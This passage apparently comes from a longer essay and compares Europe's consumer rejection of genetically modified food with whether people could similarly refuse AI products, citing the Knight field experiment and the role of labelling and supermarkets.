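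British shoppers were at first willing to buy genetically modified (GM) food. In 1996 two supermarket chains began selling a purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cost less than ordinary purée, and people bought about 1.8 million cans. Sales fell after a scientist claimed on television in 1998 that GM potatoes had harmed rats. Newspapers and campaign groups campaigned against GM food, and within about a year the big supermarket chains had removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

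After that, most Europeans avoided GM food without having to decide anything. It is uncertain how many would have kept refusing it given the choice. In an experiment published in 2007, John Knight and colleagues sold fruit from roadside stalls in five European countries and New Zealand, labelling some of it as genetically modified. When the "GM" fruit was the cheapest, a sizeable share of customers chose it. People's answers to pollsters about GM food were evidently a poor guide to what they would buy, and the same seems to be true of AI.

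Several differences made GM food much easier to refuse:

- **It offered shoppers almost nothing.** Ordinary tomato purée tastes the same, and the main benefits of GM crops went to farmers. In the terms used above, *b* was close to zero. No ordinary product does what ChatGPT does.
- **Refusing it protected the person who refused.** People feared for their own health, and someone who didn't eat GM food escaped that danger completely. Nobody can escape extinction by closing an account.
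- **People could recognise it.** European law requires a label on food if more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient is genetically modified. One in ten Americans can't tell whether they have read an AI summary.
- **Shops could refuse on everyone's behalf.** A few supermarket buyers changed what millions of people ate. The companies in a similar position with AI, such as search engines and software makers, are mostly adding it to products that people already use.

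Employers and schools could still decide not to buy AI until it met some safety standard, something like what the supermarkets did with food. In September 2026, executives were reportedly wondering how their employees' fears might affect the adoption of AI at work. So far, most of the pressure from employers has been to use AI.
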